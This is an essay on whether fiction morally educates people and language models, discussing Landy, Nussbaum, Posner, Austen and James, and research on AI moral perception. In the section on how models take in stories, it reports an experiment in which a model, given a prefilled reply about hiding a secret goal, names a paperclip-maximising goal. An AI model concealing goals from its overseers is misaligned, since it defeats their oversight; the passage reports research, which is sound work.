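# Narrative fiction as moral education for people and for AI systems

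## What it would mean to learn morality from a story

Moral education through fiction is the use of invented stories to shape how people judge and act. Parents read fables to children, schools assign novels partly in the hope of making pupils kinder, and philosophers have argued about the practice since ancient Greece. Plato worried that people who play bad characters grow to resemble them. Aristotle held, very likely in reply, that tragedy purifies the emotions, though Landy (2010) complains in *Corruption by Literature* that nobody has worked out how. The dispute now extends to language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT. Companies train these models on enormous amounts of text, a good deal of it fiction, and some developers pick or commission stories in the hope that the model will behave better.

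*Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction* (Wimmer, Currie and colleagues, 2024) defines fiction roughly as texts whose readers understand that the author does not mean them as factually true, at least in large part. This definition covers both didactic tales and literary fiction. A didactic tale, such as a fable, exists to teach a stated or obvious lesson. Literary fiction is fiction that readers value for its style and for complex characters whose motives they have to infer. A claim that "stories" improve people may be true of one kind and not the other.

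### Four ways a story might teach

The simplest idea is that a story states a lesson and the reader learns it. Landy, a literary scholar at Stanford, tests this against Chaucer's *Nun's Priest's Tale*. A rooster dreams of a fox, and his wife tells him that dreams mean nothing. A real fox then flatters him into singing with his eyes shut and carries him off. Readers come away with a moral about vanity, but the tale equally supports the moral that dreams foretell the future, which hardly anyone accepts. Readers keep the lesson they already believed, so in Landy's view the story has taught them nothing. The objection is strongest for adults, since a four-year-old with no settled view about lying has less prior belief to rely on.

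Other defenders of fiction, including Lynn Hunt and Richard Rorty, rely on empathy, which means sharing or understanding another person's feelings. (Psychologists distinguish it from theory of mind, the broader ability to work out what others think, want and feel.) These defenders think novels gradually expand the group of people a reader counts as "us". Landy answers that understanding need not lead to compassion, and that compassion can go to the wrong person. For example, a reader who sympathises throughout with the narrator of Nabokov's *Lolita*, who abducts and abuses a girl, has read the novel badly and may be worse off for it.

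A story might also train attention to particulars. By following complicated people through complicated situations, readers practice picking out the details that should matter to them. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum is the best-known defender of this view, and Landy thinks it is by far the most interesting of those he attacks. He worries that the skill can serve good or bad ends. Iago, for example, observes Othello very closely, and a torturer needs to know the victim well.

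Finally, a story can offer a character to imitate, or one to avoid becoming. Landy mentions such models only in passing, in another critic's long list of literature's supposed benefits, but this is the kind of influence Plato feared. It can work without a stated lesson and without the reader being aware of it. It also makes clear a point Landy insists on, that anyone who believes fiction can improve people has to accept that it could corrupt them too.

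One book could work in all four ways at once, so a finding that novel-readers behave better than other people would not show what they had learned.

### Perception and vocabulary at Box Hill

Moral perception is noticing, without being prompted, which features of a particular situation matter morally. In *Moral perception and particularity* (1994), the philosopher Lawrence Blum points out that a person may reason well, hold strict principles and deliberate with skill, but that all of this may be useless if she does not see that her situation is a moral one. Moral vocabulary is the ability to use moral words and state accepted verdicts, whether or not one notices when they apply.

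Quite ordinary people can sincerely hold a moral principle and still fail to notice when it applies. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, takes up an example from the philosopher Karen Jones. Peter sincerely opposes sexism. He recognises gross cases, and when somebody explains why a subtler remark was sexist he can sometimes see it, but he misses the next subtle remark. Hills holds that moral understanding is a set of abilities, such as giving the reasons for a verdict in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion in a similar but not identical case. People acquire these abilities mostly by practice, much as they learn to swim, and being told the verdict does not supply them. However, her list of abilities starts from a person who already has the relevant information, and that person must first use perception to pick it out.

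A scene from Jane Austen's novel *Emma* shows what this step involves. Emma Woodhouse, rich and clever, is picnicking at Box Hill with a group that includes Miss Bates, a poor and talkative older woman who has known her from infancy. A young man flirting with Emma proposes a game in which each guest must say one very clever thing, two moderately clever things or three very dull ones. Miss Bates says cheerfully that three dull things will suit her. Emma replies that there may be a difficulty, since she will be "limited as to number—only three at once". Miss Bates takes a moment to understand, and then "a slight blush" shows that the joke could pain her. She says she will try to hold her tongue, another guest offers a riddle, and the party moves on.

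Much later, as they wait for the carriages, Mr Knightley, an old friend, tells Emma what she has done. Emma tries to laugh it off. She says that nobody could have helped saying it, that it was not so very bad, and that Miss Bates probably did not understand. She adds that Miss Bates is both good and ridiculous. Knightley agrees, and says he would let the remark pass if Miss Bates were prosperous. But she is poor, has come down in the world and will probably sink further, and Emma has humbled her in front of her own niece and of people who will follow Emma's example.

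One reader might enjoy the joke and be able to explain why it was cruel only after reading Knightley's speech. Another might feel uncomfortable as soon as Miss Bates blushes, remembering from earlier chapters that she has little money and depends on her neighbours' good will. Both would give the same verdict at the end of the chapter, but only the second showed moral perception. Austen helps the reader somewhat, since the narrator mentions the pain outright, but she does this in half a sentence amid a good deal of banter and leaves the reader to work out why it is so bad to make this joke about Miss Bates.

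Emma is in the first reader's position. She has all the vocabulary she needs, and by the time the carriage is moving she is calling herself brutal and cruel. Knightley has pointed out facts she already knew, and nobody has taught her a new principle.

### Evidence that would separate the two

A test of whether a reader has learned morality from a story has to use new situations, because a reader can judge a familiar case by repeating what Knightley said about Miss Bates. Peter has trouble when he faces a new case. New situations are even more important for testing language models, whose training text probably includes *Emma* and two centuries of commentary on it.

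The morally relevant details should also be mixed with irrelevant ones. Most written test cases are short, and an editor has already cut whatever doesn't bear on the moral question, so the reader doesn't have to work out what does. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters for six language models. On twelve published cases, human raters judged every model's answers at least as good as ordinary people's. The researchers then wrote twelve new cases without morally loaded language and surrounded the relevant facts with irrelevant detail. On these, raters judged three of the six models significantly worse than ordinary people at identifying what mattered. The new cases differed from the old ones in novelty, wording and amount of irrelevant detail at once, so the study doesn't show which of these caused the worse results.

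Later models look steadier. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on 1,000 cases, each with and without distracting material such as an unrelated emotional anecdote or an old chat log. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but the content stayed much the same. Lists for the two versions of a case scored between 0.80 and 0.86 on a measure of similarity in meaning, compared with an average of about 0.61 for lists from unrelated cases. The paper concedes that a model producing the same generic list every time would pass. Both studies also asked the models outright for the morally relevant features, which told them there was something to find. Emma, too, could probably have listed the morally relevant features of the picnic if someone had asked her to.

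Research on the internals of models gives another reason to keep moral words out of the prompt. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one respect, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one, and gave them to 14 models with and without the word "morally" at the end. In seven of these models they had located internal features, recurring patterns of activity, that distinguish moral prompts from neutral ones. Most of these features responded to the word "morally" and much less to what the phrase described. The models did carry information about the subject, since they favoured the human annotators' answer 81 to 92% of the time when a prompt called for the kind of standard at stake (moral, practical, a matter of manners and so on). But an experimenter who always included "morally"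 could easily have thought the features were responding to the cruelty when they were mostly responding to the word.

Good judgement also does not guarantee good conduct. Emma can judge well in a quiet carriage, but she fails on Box Hill, where she is bored, flattered and has an audience. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues note the same limit in their own results, which concern reasoning about written cases and do not carry over to how a model acts. A good test would therefore require the reader or model to act while busy with another task, and check whether the presence of someone who could be hurt changes what they do.

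### How a language model takes in a story

To train a language model on a novel, software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next token a little more probable. Training lowers the sum of −log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁) over all positions *t*, where *x*ₜ is the actual token at position *t*. The penalty is larger when the model gave the actual token a lower probability. Developers repeat this over a very large body of text in a stage called pretraining.

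Suppose the text breaks off just before the word "blush" in the sentence about Miss Bates. The model will predict the word better if its weights capture something about how people react to humiliation, but also if they capture only that "blush" often follows "a slight" in novels of the period. The training procedure does not distinguish between the two, so even a single prediction could reflect either perception or vocabulary.

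In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, argue that a model needs more than stock phrases to predict so much text well. They took a model that had only been pretrained and gave it the opening of a story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. In the model's continuation, David writes her a lukewarm reference. To produce that, they say, a model has to represent what each character wants and believes, somewhat as an author does. One good continuation is weak evidence of a general ability, but it shows the kind of thing pretraining can produce without any lessons in ethics.

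The model then goes through midtraining, where it does the same prediction exercise for a shorter time on text that developers have selected, which can include particular stories. Post-training uses conversations and tasks to turn the text predictor into an assistant, by making the replies that developers prefer more probable. Researchers also fine-tune existing models, which means training them further on a small, chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning takes little enough computing that researchers can use it to test the effect of a single batch of stories.

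Even after post-training, a language model works by continuing a text. When a user types a question, the software places it in a transcript of a conversation between a human and an assistant, and the model writes the assistant's next turn. Marks and colleagues therefore describe the assistant as something like a character in a story, the assistant persona, whose traits post-training refines. If they are right, a prompt can work as an opening scene, and the model will tend to continue it as stories of that sort usually go. In one of their examples, the experimenters wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reply, with words about not revealing a secret goal, and the model filled in the goal of making paperclips, a stock motive of dangerous machines in writing about AI. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this goal. However, the half-written sentence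 strongly suggested a sinister goal, and they say they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the account explains.

### Why developers look to stories

Fiction is useful to developers largely because nobody can write down everything a decent assistant ought to notice. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues observe that rules fixed in advance cannot anticipate every ethical consideration. *Position: Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) argues that the difficulty starts earlier, because a system must determine which aspects of a situation are relevant before it can apply any norm. There is no general method for doing that, and no unified computational account of how people do it. Knightley's rebuke of Emma illustrates the problem. A rule against teasing people would be too broad, since he admits that he would excuse the joke if Miss Bates were rich. A rule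 that listed her poverty, her niece and Emma's standing in the village would be too narrow to apply beyond that one picnic.

Austen describes a case in enough detail for readers to see what went wrong, without stating a rule. Literature contains a huge number of such cases. Some may well reflect values that nobody has put into words, and a model trained to predict these stories might learn those values too. This hope is reasonable, but a value that nobody has stated is hard to test for. Marks and colleagues make the more specific proposal of adding stories with admirable AI characters to the training data, so that a model has better material to draw on for the assistant persona than stories about scheming machines.

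Both plans have the same problem, which is that fiction is full of bad behaviour, much of it attractive. The chapter with Knightley's speech also has Emma's joke, which is funny, and pretraining makes a model better at producing both. Developers still have to make the assistant resemble the right character, either by choosing the stories or in post-training.

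## Nussbaum on The Golden Bowl: the claim that novels train moral attention

Martha Nussbaum argues that fiction trains moral perception, and she based much of her case on one novel, Henry James's *The Golden Bowl* (1904). She set out the argument in "Finely Aware and Richly Responsible" (1985), whose title is a phrase of James's, and developed it in the essay collection *Love's Knowledge* (1990). She claims that reading such a novel well is itself a kind of moral work that no list of principles could do for the reader.

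### The steps of the argument

Nussbaum begins with Aristotle's remark that in ethics "the discernment rests with perception". Hole's *Nussbaum on Moral Perception and the Priority of the Particular* lists three things that Nussbaum thinks general rules leave out. Situations contain features nobody anticipated, as when a doctor meets symptoms that the textbooks don't describe. The same feature can matter differently in different contexts. In Aristotle's example, how much Milo the wrestler should eat depends on his size, his training and whether he has a match tomorrow. And people matter as individuals. Maggie Verver, the heroine of *The Golden Bowl*, loves her father, and a stranger who matched him in every describable respect could not replace him.

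Nussbaum uses this to argue that particulars have priority over principles. A principle has authority only if it is correct, and it is correct only if it gets the particular cases right, which no formula covering a great many cases will always do. Aristotle compares good judgement to the flexible metal strip that builders on Lesbos used to measure curved stone. Nussbaum still accepts that two people in exactly the same situation, with exactly the same history, ought in many cases to act alike, but a rule that specific is of little use to anyone else. Other daughters can take "a direction of thought" from Maggie, which is to be as sensitive to their own fathers' characters and histories as she is to hers.

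If acting well depends on details, an account of good conduct has to include them and the effort of making them out. Nussbaum therefore holds that literary form is part of what a novel says, and that a paraphrase in a very different style will not, in general, express the same view of life. In another of James's late novels, *The Ambassadors*, Lambert Strether travels to Europe to bring home the son of his fiancée, Mrs Newsome, who lives by fixed principles and speaks in crisp sentences. Strether talks slowly, with pauses and dashes, because he is still trying to see what is in front of him, so rewriting his speeches in her style would turn his outlook into hers.

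Finally, readers have to do for themselves some of what the characters do. They work out who knows what, change their minds about people, and feel sympathy or alarm. Nussbaum (2003) writes in *Literature and Ethical Theory* that the text does not simply represent ethical deliberation, "it incites it". She counts these acts as moral activity, whatever the reader does afterwards. She also thinks, more cautiously, that they are practice for life. Readers exercise an astuteness and mercy that they may "at least aim at" in their own affairs, where self-interest gets in the way. She supports this claim about what reading does to people by interpreting novels, without measuring readers.

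*Love's Knowledge* gives several reasons why a novel might be better practice than life. It takes readers beyond their own small circle, offers sharper experience than most of what happens to them, and leaves them free of personal jealousy because the story isn't theirs. Friends can also discuss it. Singleton, in *Henry James*, replies that these same features make a novel unlike the situations where people have to act. Most people lack the leisure of James's characters, and nobody can set aside jealousy just by deciding to. An author has also chosen which events to include and how to describe them. This last point somewhat weakens Nussbaum's argument, because choosing what to look at is a large part of moral perception, and the novelist has done much of it before the reader starts.

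### Maggie and her father on the bench

Adam Verver is a very rich American widower who collects art and lives in England with his only child, Maggie. She marries Amerigo, an Italian prince without money, and then encourages her father to marry her friend Charlotte, not knowing that Charlotte and Amerigo were once lovers. Maggie and her father still spend most of their time together, and their spouses resume their affair. Maggie finds out but says nothing to her father, and cannot tell how much he has guessed.

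In chapter 37 of the Standard Ebooks edition, Maggie and her father, Adam, slip away from their guests on a July afternoon and sit on an old bench in the park. In summary, Adam offers to take Charlotte back to America to save Maggie's marriage, and Maggie accepts, though neither of them says anything of the kind.

Maggie and Adam talk about whether they have been selfish. Maggie says that Amerigo is her motive in everything, and that a person who loves deeply enough is beyond jealousy. As Adam listens, he seems to see her as "a creature consciously floating and shining in a warm summer sea". His own swimming days are over, but he can enjoy the sight from the shore, and he knows that it might not have happened without him. Nussbaum regards this picture as a moral achievement apart from anything Adam goes on to do. Moral knowledge, she writes, is "seeing a complex, concrete reality in a highly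 lucid and richly responsive way". A father could know that his daughter is a grown woman with a sexual life and still resent it. Adam sees it with pleasure, so he can let her go without making her feel guilty.

Maggie then tells him that he is her victim and that she sacrifices him. He asks to what. If she names Amerigo, she will confirm that something is wrong in her marriage, and by implication in his. She manages to say "to everything and to everyone". A little later he says, smiling, that her talking like this makes him want to ship back to American City, the town at home where he is a public benefactor. He means with Charlotte, and he adds that it would serve Maggie right. He makes the offer sound like a teasing threat so that she can accept it without thanking him, since thanks would force them both to admit what it was for. She tells him that she believes in him more than anyone,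 and they embrace without tears.

The one-sentence summary would fit equally well if Adam had announced his sacrifice and made Maggie watch him suffer. It leaves out his tact, which is most of what makes his conduct admirable. It also removes the uncertainty in the scene. James tells it mostly from Maggie's side, Adam never says what he knows, and even the image of the sea creature is qualified with "might have been". Like Maggie, readers have to judge from a smile or a change of tone, and they may get it wrong.

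When Maggie understands her father's offer, she sees Charlotte "removed, transported, doomed". Neither she nor Adam asks whether Charlotte wants to go. The tenderness between father and daughter is so absorbing that a reader can easily miss the word "doomed", much as a reader of *Emma* can miss Miss Bates's blush.

A good commentary can point all this out, so the scene does not show that its content cannot be paraphrased. Singleton notices that Nussbaum later made a weaker claim. In a 1998 reply to the judge Richard Posner, she wrote that readers need novels to investigate and assess Aristotle's view properly, which leaves open whether a philosopher could state the view without them. The weaker claim is enough for the argument about training. Someone who has read the commentary knows that "doomed" matters but, like Emma after Knightley's speech, learned this by being told and has had no practice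 in noticing it.

### Murdoch's mother-in-law

The idea that looking properly at another person is a moral act predates Nussbaum. Panizza, in *The Ethics of Attention*, traces it to the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, who took the word "attention" from the French philosopher and mystic Simone Weil. For Weil, attention means waiting patiently and setting one's own will aside so that something real can appear. She wrote that it is enough to know that a hungry man exists as much as oneself, and "the rest follows of itself". Panizza tells of a homeless man in Los Angeles who believed he was invisible until a boy handed him a pamphlet. Presumably many people had seen him before then without attending to him.

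Murdoch's own example, from her essay "The Idea of Perfection", is about a mother-in-law, M, who thinks her son has married beneath him. M finds her daughter-in-law, D, pert, unpolished and tiresomely juvenile, but always behaves beautifully towards her. Murdoch supposes that D has since emigrated or died, so M's thoughts cannot affect how she treats her. M then reflects that she may be snobbish, old-fashioned and jealous, and decides to look again. She gradually comes to see D as spontaneous and delightfully youthful. Murdoch was arguing against philosophers who located morality in choices and observable actions, and who would have had to say that nothing morally important had happened here. As Panizza explains, the example is meant to show that an inner change can matter morally even if no action follows.

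M ends up with kinder adjectives for D, but she could have adopted them out of politeness or sentimentality without looking at D again. Murdoch grants that some people would say M was deceiving herself, but stipulates that M now sees D more justly. In real life nobody could stipulate this, and an observer couldn't infer it from M's behaviour, which was perfect all along. The example makes a good case that attention matters, but it also shows how hard it would be to find out whether a novel had improved anyone's attention. Nussbaum's Adam does for his daughter roughly what M does for D, but James has several hundred pages in which to show Adam's attention, while Murdoch gives only a list of adjectives.

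### A gossip in the same novel

Landy thinks Nussbaum's favourite novel contains a counterexample to her theory. Fanny Assingham, a family friend, takes an intense, detailed interest in everyone's entanglements and discusses them at length with her husband. Landy calls her a world-class gossip and, borrowing the words of Nussbaum's title, says she is finely aware without being richly responsible. Maggie makes a similar point on the bench when she tells her father that Fanny sometimes thinks people fools but doesn't so much mind their being wicked. Landy also gives Iago and Mlle Vinteuil, the inventive sadist in Proust, as examples of close attention in the service of cruelty, and he observes that anyone with a sibling has their own evidence that the two can go together.

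Fanny is less detached than Landy's argument requires. When Maggie shows her the golden bowl, through which Maggie has learned of the old connection between Amerigo and Charlotte, Fanny smashes it on the floor, partly to protect her friend. Nussbaum can also reply that she always meant more than observation. On her account emotions are part of perceiving, because they depend on beliefs about what is important, and someone who sees an injury without minding it has missed something about it. She also praises Maggie for knowing when to stop looking, a restraint that gossips lack. Near the end of the novel Maggie hides her face rather than go on watching her husband's distress, and Nussbaum takes this as a recognition that love requires people "not to see too much".

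This works fairly well for Fanny but less well for the sadist, who sees accurately and with strong feeling. Nussbaum has to say that a sadist has the wrong feelings and therefore does not fully perceive. She can define perception this way, but her claim about novels is then harder to defend, because they would have to train kindness as well as acuteness. The difficulty of James's sentences does not guarantee that they train kindness. A reader could finish *The Golden Bowl* better at interpreting silences and use the skill to conceal an affair, as Charlotte and Amerigo do. Landy's objection is compatible with the more modest claim that novels can make people more observant, though how people use that skill depends largely on what they already care about.

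### James or George Eliot

Maitzen (2006), in *Martha Nussbaum and the Moral Life of Middlemarch*, accepts Nussbaum's theory that literary form has moral significance but thinks she chose the wrong novelist in Henry James. Even James's admirers call the prose of *The Golden Bowl* baroque, daunting and impenetrable. Nussbaum describes author and reader as friends thinking together, but Maitzen suspects that readers who struggle to follow the sentences will mostly learn that the author is cleverer than they are. She also complains that James keeps readers inside one limited point of view at a time and gives them neither his own judgement nor enough information to form theirs. As a result, she argues, they can do little more than admire the artistry, when ethics requires them to make decisions.

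Maitzen proposes George Eliot's *Middlemarch* instead, where the narrator comments openly on the characters. In one passage the narrator describes a polished steel surface covered in scratches that run in every direction. A candle held up to it makes the scratches seem to form circles around the flame, and the narrator explains that the candle stands for anyone's egoism. In another, Casaubon, a cold and rather unpleasant scholar, has just learned that his heart may kill him. Readers first see a black figure pacing between the yew trees. The narrator then moves to what "we" feel about death, then to "I must die—and soon", and then back to Casaubon. Maitzen argues that the change of pronouns takes readers from observing him to sharing his situation, though they do not forget his faults.

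Nussbaum could accept most of this. She says her claims cover only a few works she loves and others that share their relevant properties, not literature or even novels in general. The passage about Casaubon supports her theory of form as well as anything in James does, since the paraphrase "Eliot makes us pity Casaubon" loses the effect entirely. The complaint that James offers no decisions also seems exaggerated, because the conversation on the bench settles where four people will live.

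Eliot, however, gives readers more help than James does. Her narrator tells them where to look, and at one point interrupts a sentence about Casaubon's young wife to ask "but why always Dorothea?" The question is a prompt, and moral perception means noticing without one. A reader who pauses at "doomed" in *The Golden Bowl* has noticed more without help, but many readers will never get that far, and they gain nothing from an exercise they cannot do, so a teacher could reasonably start with Eliot. For the same reason, Maitzen's charge of elitism is most serious for Nussbaum's practical proposal that novels of the kind she analyses should be a large part of the education of citizens and public servants.

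### Whether perception needs principles

Nussbaum says that people perceive moral particulars before principles and without inference. Hole thinks this forces her to choose between two unattractive positions. Suppose Milo, a wrestler, is at a buffet and sees that the white meat, rather than the doughnut, is the right thing for him to eat. If he uses no principle, it is unclear why this counts as knowledge. If another wrestler saw the doughnut as right, Milo would have no principled way to criticise him. Milo also seems to need some idea of healthy eating to know where to look. Moral education becomes puzzling too, since a child who learns only that it is wrong to take this flower from this garden has learned nothing about the next garden.

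Alternatively, Milo may see the meat as falling under a principle he absorbed so long ago that he no longer has to think about it. This is more plausible, but it means the particular did not come first. It also means Nussbaum's view is no longer distinctive, because Kantians and utilitarians also have to recognise the cases to which their principles apply. Singleton shows that Kant said so himself. A rule cannot determine when it applies, because that would take a second rule, which would need a third, and so on, so at some point a person has to judge the case without one.

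Hole advises Nussbaum to take the second option and drop the priority of particulars. *Love's Knowledge* already has some of what she would need in what she calls perceptive equilibrium, where people adjust their principles and perceptions to fit each other and neither is final. Two people who see a situation differently can then ask for more details, compare it with other cases and check whether their judgements are consistent.

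The argument about novels depends very little on the claim of priority. Peter, the sincere opponent of sexism who misses the subtle remark, already has his principle but lacks the ability to recognise new cases where it applies. Novels could still exercise that ability. Without priority, however, Nussbaum loses her claim to a special partnership between James and Aristotle. Three days before the conversation on the bench, Maggie falsely assures Charlotte that she has no complaint against her. Singleton doubts that Aristotle would call this a good choice, since Maggie is partly jealous and is protecting a false harmony. Singleton also suggests that a Kantian could profitably read the same scene and ask whether the lie fails to respect Charlotte's humanity.

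### Why novels need theory

Nussbaum argues that neither novels nor moral theory is sufficient without the other. Her 2003 paper is largely a reply to Cora Diamond, one of the philosophers who lean towards replacing moral philosophy with novels. Diamond accuses many moral philosophers of "obtuseness on principle", because they treat the facts of a situation as obvious and discuss only how to choose. Nussbaum agrees that this is a serious mistake, but denies that all the great theorists make it.

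One reason is that James's outlook is disputable. Nussbaum admits that reading him has the moral value she claims only if Aristotle was roughly right about morality, and that a committed utilitarian has no independent reason to turn to James for ethical understanding. A fair-minded reader should therefore study Kant and Bentham too, and may decide that some of James's apparent insight was mere partiality. People would not see clearly if philosophers left them alone, because they already live by half-baked theories taken from economics, religion and convention. Fine perception is "an achievement, not a default position". A reader can enjoy Dickens and entirely miss his attack on reducing human values to a single measure.

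In her most important reason, Nussbaum concedes a good deal to Landy. Ordinary experience is often corrupt, and fiction can make it worse. For every reader who has learned from Faulkner or Dickens to embrace people with mental disabilities, she writes, there are dozens whose crude stereotypes other books have confirmed. She doesn't say where this ratio comes from, but the worry is reasonable. Readers need principles, even rough ones, to choose between books and to criticise the ones they love. Novels also give some characters more attention than others, and readers usually prefer characters who resemble themselves. Nussbaum therefore wants a theory of human dignity that covers people nobody has written a novel about. Such a theory would also help readers notice characters the novel has encouraged them to overlook. Someone who believes that no person should be used merely for others' convenience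 has a reason to return to the scene on the bench and ask what Charlotte wanted.

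## Posner's case against novels as moral education

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, thought that Nussbaum was wrong about readers and that her approach was bad for literature. He set out his objections in *Against Ethical Criticism* (1997), and Nussbaum and the literary critic Wayne Booth replied the following year. Posner was writing partly against colleagues in law schools who hoped novels would produce better lawyers and judges. One of them, Robin West, had written that literature "makes us better people."

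### Three theses and a concession

Posner's first thesis is that immersion in literature does not make anyone a better citizen or a better person. He also holds that offensive moral views do not spoil a great work and admirable ones do not rescue a mediocre one, and that an author's character should not affect how readers value the author's books. Only the first thesis is about moral education, so a reader could accept the other two and still think that reading Dickens makes people kinder.

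Posner accepts that books have effects and that novels convey information and opinions, often very forcefully. He says few people doubt that *Uncle Tom's Cabin* helped the campaign against slavery, and he cites the common belief that Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle* led to federal regulation of food. He also allows that somebody might pick out works that improve their readers, but he says these would be "a skewed sample". This concedes a good deal to Nussbaum, because her claim was only about selected works. She can agree with Posner's thesis if it is about literature in general.

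They do disagree about *The Golden Bowl*, which Posner thinks has no power to edify. He points out that a reader can side with the adulterers and find Maggie an insufferable rich girl, or think it unjust that Charlotte loses because she is poor, or be disturbed by how close Maggie is to her father. He argues that the novel offers no guidance because it does not push readers towards any one of these responses. This is a good objection to the idea that James teaches verdicts, but a weaker one to the idea that he trains moral perception, because a reader who saw all these things would have noticed a great deal. Posner adds in a note that Nussbaum herself, in a 1995 essay on objectification, criticised Maggie and Adam for treating their spouses "as fine antique furniture". By then she was reading the novel with a theory of objectification in mind, which may partly explain what she saw.

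### Germans, a judge and some professors

Posner's best-known evidence is Germany, which people often called the most cultured nation. Its culture did not protect it from the Kaiser or Hitler, and cultured Germans served both, often with enthusiasm. Thomas Mann, whom Posner calls the country's greatest novelist, publicly defended Imperial Germany during the First World War.

This refutes the claim that literature makes people immune to political evil. It does not rule out a smaller benefit, because reading could make people less likely to support such evil even if many readers still did. To look for that benefit, a historian would have to compare Germans who read a lot with Germans of the same class, age and religion who did not, and see how many in each group joined the Nazi Party and how many hid a neighbour. Posner compares Germany with the more philistine United States, but the two countries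 differed in much besides their reading.

Posner's second example is Oliver Wendell Holmes, whom he considers probably the best-read judge in Supreme Court history. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927) Holmes upheld the forced sterilisation of a young woman, Carrie Buck, on the ground that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". Posner cites a 1923 letter as evidence that Holmes had read Jane Austen, in reply to anyone who thinks her novels would have helped.

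One man's example cannot show what reading does on average, and nobody knows what Holmes would have been like without books. Still, his example is awkward for Nussbaum in a way that Germany's is not, because his failure was so clearly one of attention. He dismissed Buck, her mother and her baby daughter in six words. The trial record he worked from partly excuses him, because Buck's own lawyer had called no witnesses, although a more attentive judge might have wondered why.

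Posner then turns to people who read for a living, quoting another critic's remark that professors of literature do not appear to lead better lives than anyone else and are often venomous about one another. He later asserts that moral philosophers, literary critics and English majors are no more moral than their peers in other fields. Here he at least names a comparison group, but he gives no figures. In a study published in 2014, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared ethics professors with other professors on matters such as voting, giving to charity and answering students' emails, and found that the ethicists behaved no better overall. The ethicists were much more likely to condemn eating meat, but not clearly less likely to have eaten it at their last dinner. These results support Posner's claim about moral philosophers, but the study did not test novel-readers.

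His last body of evidence is the immorality in the classics, including slavery and human sacrifice in the *Iliad*, anti-Semitism in Shakespeare and Dickens, and contempt for the poor and the deformed, often with the author's apparent approval. He concludes that the "world of literature is a moral anarchy". This is evidence about what the books contain, not how they affect readers. Posner himself thinks readers take little of it to heart and accept obsolete ethics in an old book as calmly as they accept obsolete weapons.

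Posner's survey also puts Austen and James among the novelists whose leisured characters live off the work of people the author barely mentions. This is a more serious objection than his more colourful ones, because readers can object to cruelty on the page but find it much harder to notice that people have been left out. In the Box Hill scene in *Emma*, the servants appear in half a sentence, to tell the party that the carriages are coming. Someone who learns from the novel to notice Miss Bates's blush gets no practice in noticing who carried the lunch up the hill.

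### Choosing the novels

In *Poetic Justice* (1995), Nussbaum turned from private life to public policy and built her argument on three novels. She thinks Dickens's *Hard Times* can teach readers that economic reasoning leaves out much of human life. She hopes E. M. Forster's *Maurice* will win their sympathy for closeted gay men, and Richard Wright's *Native Son* will do the same for poor black Americans. Posner objects that she believed all this before she chose the books. If literature were a source of moral insight, he argues, a critic would compare novels with opposed outlooks. He suggests pairing *Native Son* with *Prester John*, John Buchan's colonial adventure story. He also asks why she did not use *Othello*, a far greater work, and suspects she left it out because it has too many traces of racism to serve as a lesson against racism.

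Posner has his own stake in this, since *Hard Times* satirizes people who think as economists do, and he argues at some length that no economist today makes the mistakes of Dickens's Mr Gradgrind. But the charge of preselection does not depend on his view of economics, and Nussbaum admits in "Exactly and Responsibly", her 1998 reply, that her argument covers only "a narrow group of pre-selected works". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Criticism of Art*, which quotes the reply at length, treats this as answering much of Posner's case. The restriction does answer his point about the atrocities in the *Iliad*, since they are no evidence against *Hard Times*.

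It does not address the circularity Posner describes. If a reader's moral theory picks the novels, and the novels then confirm the theory, the verdicts came from the theory. Booth unintentionally gives an example when he reports that he enjoys Rabelais less than he used to because feminism has made him aware of the misogyny. He had presumably read Rabelais with great care before that without noticing it.

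The circularity matters less if the aim is to train perception. Medical students learn to see fractures from X-rays that their teacher has already diagnosed. But the teacher can confirm a fracture by other means. When one critic chooses the novels, decides what is important in them and judges whether the students have seen it, nobody can tell whether the students have become more observant or have only learned to agree with the critic. Posner's pairings would help, because a student who had learned to observe, and not just to approve of *Native Son*, ought to notice which people Buchan treats as background.

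### Nussbaum and Booth reply

Booth called his reply "Why Banning Ethical Criticism Is a Serious Mistake", but Posner had not proposed a ban. He feared that critics who give literature a public duty make it easier for the state to regulate it.

Nussbaum, speaking for Booth as well as herself, wrote that their claim about the effects of reading concerned what happens between the novel and the mind "during the time of reading". They held that a good novel will have a good influence, other things being equal, but that the hours spent reading need not outweigh the rest of a person's life, and they did not claim that reading more would make that likelier. The reader also has to be immersed, not reading "just as a painful duty". Nussbaum agreed with Posner that empathy is not enough to produce good action, but she thought it likely to lead to compassion in people who learned as children to care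 about others.

These qualifications accommodate Holmes and the cultured Germans, perhaps too easily. A defender of the theory can say that any well-read person who behaves badly had the wrong childhood or read without immersion, so no example could count against the theory unless somebody measured those things beforehand. The point about quantity also makes the theory harder to use, because a law school deciding whether to add novels to its courses would want to know whether more reading helps. Nussbaum was not always so cautious. Landy quotes a 1999 article in which she says it is "impossible" to care about characters as a text invites without awakening definite moral and political interests.

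Nussbaum also accused Posner of contradicting himself. He writes that literature helps people make sense of their lives, and that someone reading Donne's love poems may realise that love is what matters most to them. She replied that this "is what I have been saying all along". They disagree partly about the word "ethical", which Nussbaum applies to any question about how to live. But Posner adds that the self a reader discovers may not be a nice one. Another reader might learn from Yeats that he finds war thrilling, which teaches him something about how he wants to live but doesn't improve him morally.

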